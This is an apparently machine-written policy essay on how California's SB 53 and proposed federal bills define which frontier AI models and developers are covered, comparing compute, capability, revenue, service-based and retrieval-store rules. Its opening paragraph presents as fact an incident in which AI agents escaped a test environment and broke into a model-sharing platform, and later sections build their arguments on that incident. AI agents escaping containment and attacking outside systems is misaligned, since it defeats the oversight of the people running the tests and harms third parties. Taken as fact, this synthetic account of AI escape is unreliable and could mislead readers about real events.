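In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

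On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked for recommendations on at least four subjects, but not on the compute threshold. The subjects include independent evaluators inside the labs, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

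The resulting report came out on November 18. Its main recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input.

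None of these headline recommendations changes the 10^26 figure, but the report seems to propose changing which companies are covered. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions to the report. In it, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, agrees that heavy investment in AI research should make a company a "large frontier developer" whatever its revenue. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project praises the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws."

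According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, the review says that the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. In the executive order, Newsom asked for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent ones, which suggests that the current definition is the problem. Both explanations could be right, since SB 53 can exclude an incident because of the model involved or because of what happened. If the models were below 10^26 FLOP, a wider definition alone wouldn't bring a repeat of the break-in under the law.

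For the second review, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none as filed. The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, so the comments could not take the Hugging Face incident into account.

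The department can recommend changes but can't make them. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer as technology changed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis by the committee. Any new threshold therefore has to pass the legislature. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to start work on a stronger law in January.

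### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

Anthropic has been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. The company says the draft reflects proposals it has made to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, one-tenth of the figure in the state laws, and would apply this threshold to large developers.

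Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised revisions (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, has since proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

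David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in an October post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to bear than the big laboratories would, giving the laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports those remarks and puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

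The argument about costs is sound but incomplete. If compliance cost $1 million (a made-up figure), it would add 14% to a $7 million run at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.4% to a $70 million run at 10^26. Sacks is also right to consider the future, because computing gets cheaper and more firms will be able to afford a 10^25 run.

The hundredfold gap is a less persuasive argument. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so any of those above 10^25 are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. If the bill covered only large developers, a start-up would be exempt however much compute it used. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how Congress would define "large."

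### Three criteria and three cases

SB 53 gives the Department of Technology practical criteria for a good definition, listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. As far as possible, developers should be able to tell before they train or deploy a model whether the law covers them. The test should be simple to apply, and people outside the company should be able to check the result. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds and match a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. A federal threshold of 10^25 could therefore lead California to lower its own.

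The department's job is to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development." That job doesn't include covering dangerous small models, so the department could do it perfectly and still leave them out.

Three hypothetical systems show what different rules would cover:

- A laboratory with billions of dollars in revenue trains a leading model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would fit McCandlish's description of most of 2026's Claude models.
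- A start-up builds the system from the earlier example, with an 8-billion-parameter model (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP) and a store of a trillion tokens, and sells access to it online.
- A large company has released a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which anyone can download. A user adds a specialist store of 5,000 unpublished laboratory records, about ten million tokens in all.

| Rule | Laboratory's model | Start-up's system | Open model with user's store | Known early? | Simple? | Can outsiders check? |
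|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Yes | With records |
| Compute above 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Yes | With records |
| Designation by capability | Covered | Depends on tests | Developer only, depending on tests | No | No | With access to the model |
| Company revenue or research spending | Covered | Not covered | Developer only | Yes | Mostly | With accounts |
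| Duties on deployed services | Covered | Covered | Not covered if run privately | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Size of the store | Covered if web search counts | Covered | Not covered | Partly | No | Rarely |

The company-based row assumes that the duties extend to all of a company's models, which isn't the case under SB 53.

### Compute as a first filter

The simplest option is to keep the present threshold and use it only to decide which models need evaluation. LawAI, a legal research group, defends thresholds as a practical way to keep rules narrow and in proportion to the problem. Governments use cutoffs in other fields for the same reason, even though few characteristics change suddenly at a particular number. LawAI accepts that a threshold based on training compute may become obsolete as algorithms improve.

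The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari explains in *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Thresholds also ignore what a model can gain after training, when people use it.

The first half of this critique is more damaging than the second. A regulator could allow for an imprecise measure by setting the threshold somewhat low and accepting a few false alarms, but if the relationship keeps changing, any safety margin eventually disappears. The pace of algorithmic progress supports Hooker here, though it is a stronger argument against a fixed threshold than against using compute to compare models built at the same time.

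Ansari still regards training compute as a useful way to pick out models for a closer look, but not as a complete system of regulation. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute to produce answers. Adding a retrieval store would be a fifth.

Compute does well on SB 53's criteria of early determination and simplicity, as Heim and Koessler argued, but less well on outside verification than they suggest. Even after McCandlish's disclosure, outsiders could only guess which Claude models were below 10^26 FLOP. A regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider to check.

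### A lower threshold

With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, American law would cover the laboratory's model, as the EU's law already would. The threshold would have to be below 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the open model and below 7.2 × 10^23 to cover the start-up's. Even the 10^24 limit in MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs would allow the start-up to train its model.

Training at the start-up's level costs about half a million dollars in chip time, so a threshold that low would cover many small companies and probably some universities. The duties would still fall on the open model's developer, not on the user who added the records.

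A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, because cheaper chips bring more developers above it, many of them with harmless models, and better algorithms let models below it reach dangerous capabilities. If algorithms improve 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 would have to fall below the start-up's 7.2 × 10^23 within two years to keep covering the same capabilities. Each reduction would answer more of Hooker's objection but strengthen Sacks's, and in California each would need a new law.

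A legislature could keep the number of regulated firms from growing by covering only the ten or twenty developers with the largest training runs. But a developer couldn't know in advance whether it would be covered, because that would depend on its rivals' plans. The rule would also permanently exclude small models.

### Designation by capability

A regulator could instead designate models by what they can do, as the European Commission already can under Annex XIII. Ansari describes a proposal by Watson for a weighted framework that would combine compute with other sources of capability. This approach could account for retrieval directly, without treating a document store as a kind of training.

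But the weights would be hard to agree on, and a company could dispute each of them. Carey, another critic whom Ansari cites, objects to the EU's reliance on "systemic risk" for similar reasons. Carey thinks such a broad concept makes the law uncertain and leaves important decisions about what counts as a risk to private companies.

The other difficulty is that a developer can't know how a model will score until it has trained the model and spent most of the money. A test after training would still give a score before deployment, which goes some way towards meeting SB 53's first criterion. A model that anyone can download would have to be tested before release, because a regulator can't recall copies that people already have.

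Regulators could use compute to decide which developers must take the test, then use the results to decide which of them have further duties. For example, every developer above 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guideline figure for a general-purpose model, could be required to run the passages-supplied test on hazardous subjects before release. If public money paid for the questions, 3,000 attempts at a dollar each would cost the start-up about $3,000, or 0.6% of what it spends on training compute. Most developers would have no further duties, which should address much of Sacks's concern about costs.

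This arrangement would cover the start-up's system and the open model if they used hazardous information well. Outsiders with access to a model could also repeat the test, but they can't repeat a training run to check its compute. They would need a version without safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer would look less capable than it is. The screen would miss a few cases, because a model might do poorly when it reads a few supplied passages but much better after hours of searching and experimenting. Regulators would therefore still need the power to designate models that the screen didn't flag.

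### Revenue and research spending

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for thresholds based on revenue instead of compute. A company with high revenue can afford lawyers, evaluators and security staff, while a start-up might raise enough money for one large training run and have little left over for them. Revenue is also easy to determine early, because a rule can use the previous year's accounts.

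SB 53 already uses both revenue and compute to determine which companies face its heavier duties. Reason Foundation defends this scope as clear and limited in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, although it thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

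Under a revenue threshold, a new laboratory that raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it on research and sold nothing for two years could build one of the most capable models in the world and still not count as a large developer. The recommendation that AVERI supports would fix this by counting any developer that spends enough on research, whatever its revenue. But research spending is harder to define than revenue. A law would have to specify, for example, whether it includes shares given to employees and how much of a cloud company's data center spending counts as research.

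A company-based rule has one advantage for small models. If the duties covered everything a large company released, they would include the small models it distilled from its frontier models, which New York's amendments left out. A large company releasing the open model in the third case would have to consider what users could do with it after adding their own documents. But the start-up would stay exempt by design, even if it built the same system as a large competitor. This is the best argument against relying on revenue alone, because revenue indicates whether a company can afford safety work but doesn't show whether its model is dangerous.

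Legislators can also apply a spending test to a single model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered some modified models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Such a test would miss retrieval almost entirely, because adding a retrieval store requires no fine-tuning.

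### Duties on deployed services

Another approach is to regulate the use of models. The law could require a company that offers a powerful model to the public to identify high-risk customers, watch for misuse and keep records, whatever the model's training compute. SB 1047 went partly in this direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as on developers, while SB 53 and New York's law apply only to developers.

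Ansari's taxonomy is the most detailed assessment of whether this could work. It covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement while a model is running. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative," using evidence from four major providers. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use, but that doesn't mean the technology is reliable enough for a regulator. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, giving five the same rating and the other two a rating one point away.

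The mechanisms work best when the company running the model cooperates and the person misusing it has limited skill. Ansari found none adequate against a state running its own models. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may remain. The ratings apply to large commercial services, so they have little bearing on a model on someone's own computer.

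Cloud companies could help with enforcement. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari summarizes, want the US government to require these companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify customers under anti-money-laundering rules. Extending this from training to everyday use would be harder because a popular model receives a constant stream of small, often automated requests, whereas a training run has one customer who rents many chips for weeks. Checking each request would also intrude much more on users' privacy.

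A threshold based on inference-time compute would work poorly because it would mostly identify popular services. An agent with 3 billion active parameters might make 1,500 tool calls per question, the most that Sage-A1.5 could make in its BrowseComp tests, and process 5,000 new tokens each time. That would take about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP per question, or 4.5 × 10^19 for a thousand difficult questions. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do this in about 31 hours. A homework service that answered ten million simple questions a day, at the earlier figure of 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP each, would use about 30 times as much compute every day.

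Duties based on the type of service avoid this problem and suit the start-up's system particularly well. A retrieval system can record which passages it found for each question, whereas a large model gives no record of which facts in its weights it used. The start-up could therefore notice when a customer repeatedly retrieved hazardous material and block those passages. It would know its duties before launch, and an inspector could check its records, although a dishonest company might alter them.

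In the third case, the user runs the open model at home, so there may be no service to regulate. Rules that apply only after release would also miss some dangers at large laboratories. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so a law would have to cover internal use too.

### Why the size of a store is a poor measure

A law that counts everything that contributes to a model's capabilities has reason to count the retrieval store too. It seems arbitrary to include private synthetic text used in training but ignore a trillion tokens that the model draws on every time it answers. However, it is difficult to find a meaningful number for the store's contribution.

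Counting the FLOP used to embed the store would add almost nothing to the total, as the earlier calculation showed. A regulator could instead multiply the model's training compute by a factor for retrieval. A factor of 3 to 7, the measured range, would raise the start-up's total from 7.2 × 10^23 to between 2.2 × 10^24 and 5.0 × 10^24, at most about half of the EU's threshold. Nearly any model can use a search tool, so the same factor would have to apply to almost all of them, which would amount to lowering the threshold three- to sevenfold.

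A limit on the store's size in tokens or gigabytes would be worse. The start-up's trillion-token store is 100,000 times the size of the user's collection of laboratory records, but it may contain nothing that a person couldn't find with a search engine. A size limit would cover ordinary libraries and web indexes but miss the unpublished records. It would also be easy to avoid. A company could discard low-quality text, as Lyu and colleagues did, and still have a useful store, or it could divide a large collection among several owners and search all the parts at once. If the model searches the live web, the store has no definite size.

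The earlier formula for a model's score with a store shows why size is the wrong thing to count. Subtracting the closed-book score, C, from both sides gives:

gain from the store ≈ h × (S − C)

Here S is the score with the passages supplied, and h is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the store contains the needed passages and the search finds them. The store's size affects the gain only through h. Model B from the earlier example scores 15% closed-book and 78% with the passages supplied. If the hit rate on a set of hazardous laboratory questions is 20% for a trillion tokens of web text and 80% for the ten million tokens of laboratory records, the web text adds about 13 points and the records add about 50. These hit rates are invented, but they show how a much smaller store could add far more risk.

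### Regulating what the store contains

A better rule would treat the two parts of that formula separately. The model's developer controls S − C, which the screening test would measure once for each version. The store's owner controls which passages the search can find, so the owner's duties could depend on what the store contains. A government could publish a short list of especially hazardous, non-public material, such as detailed unpublished records of work that makes dangerous pathogens spread more easily. Anyone who put listed material into a searchable store would have to limit access and log searches, whatever model they used.

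The start-up would probably have to run a screening test and check that its trillion tokens included nothing on the list. A company that later bought a private archive would have to check the new documents but not evaluate the model again each time. The open model's developer would have to run the screening test before releasing the weights. The laboratory whose records the user obtained would already have had to keep them secure.

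This approach would meet SB 53's criteria fairly well. An owner can check its documents before connecting them to a model, and an inspector could search the store for listed material without running the model. The approach would be simple only if the list were short and specific. A vague category such as "dual-use biology" would cover thousands of ordinary research groups and leave them unsure what was allowed.

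The list still wouldn't cover some risks. It couldn't sensibly include published papers, even though a capable model might combine many of them into something more dangerous than any one of them. People might also learn what to look for from a very specific list, so the government might have to share parts of it only with the institutions that hold such material. And a user who has stolen the records won't register the store or log the searches. None of these rules would stop someone who had both the records and the model's weights on a private computer, so in that case the safeguards have to work before the weights are released and before the records leave the laboratory.
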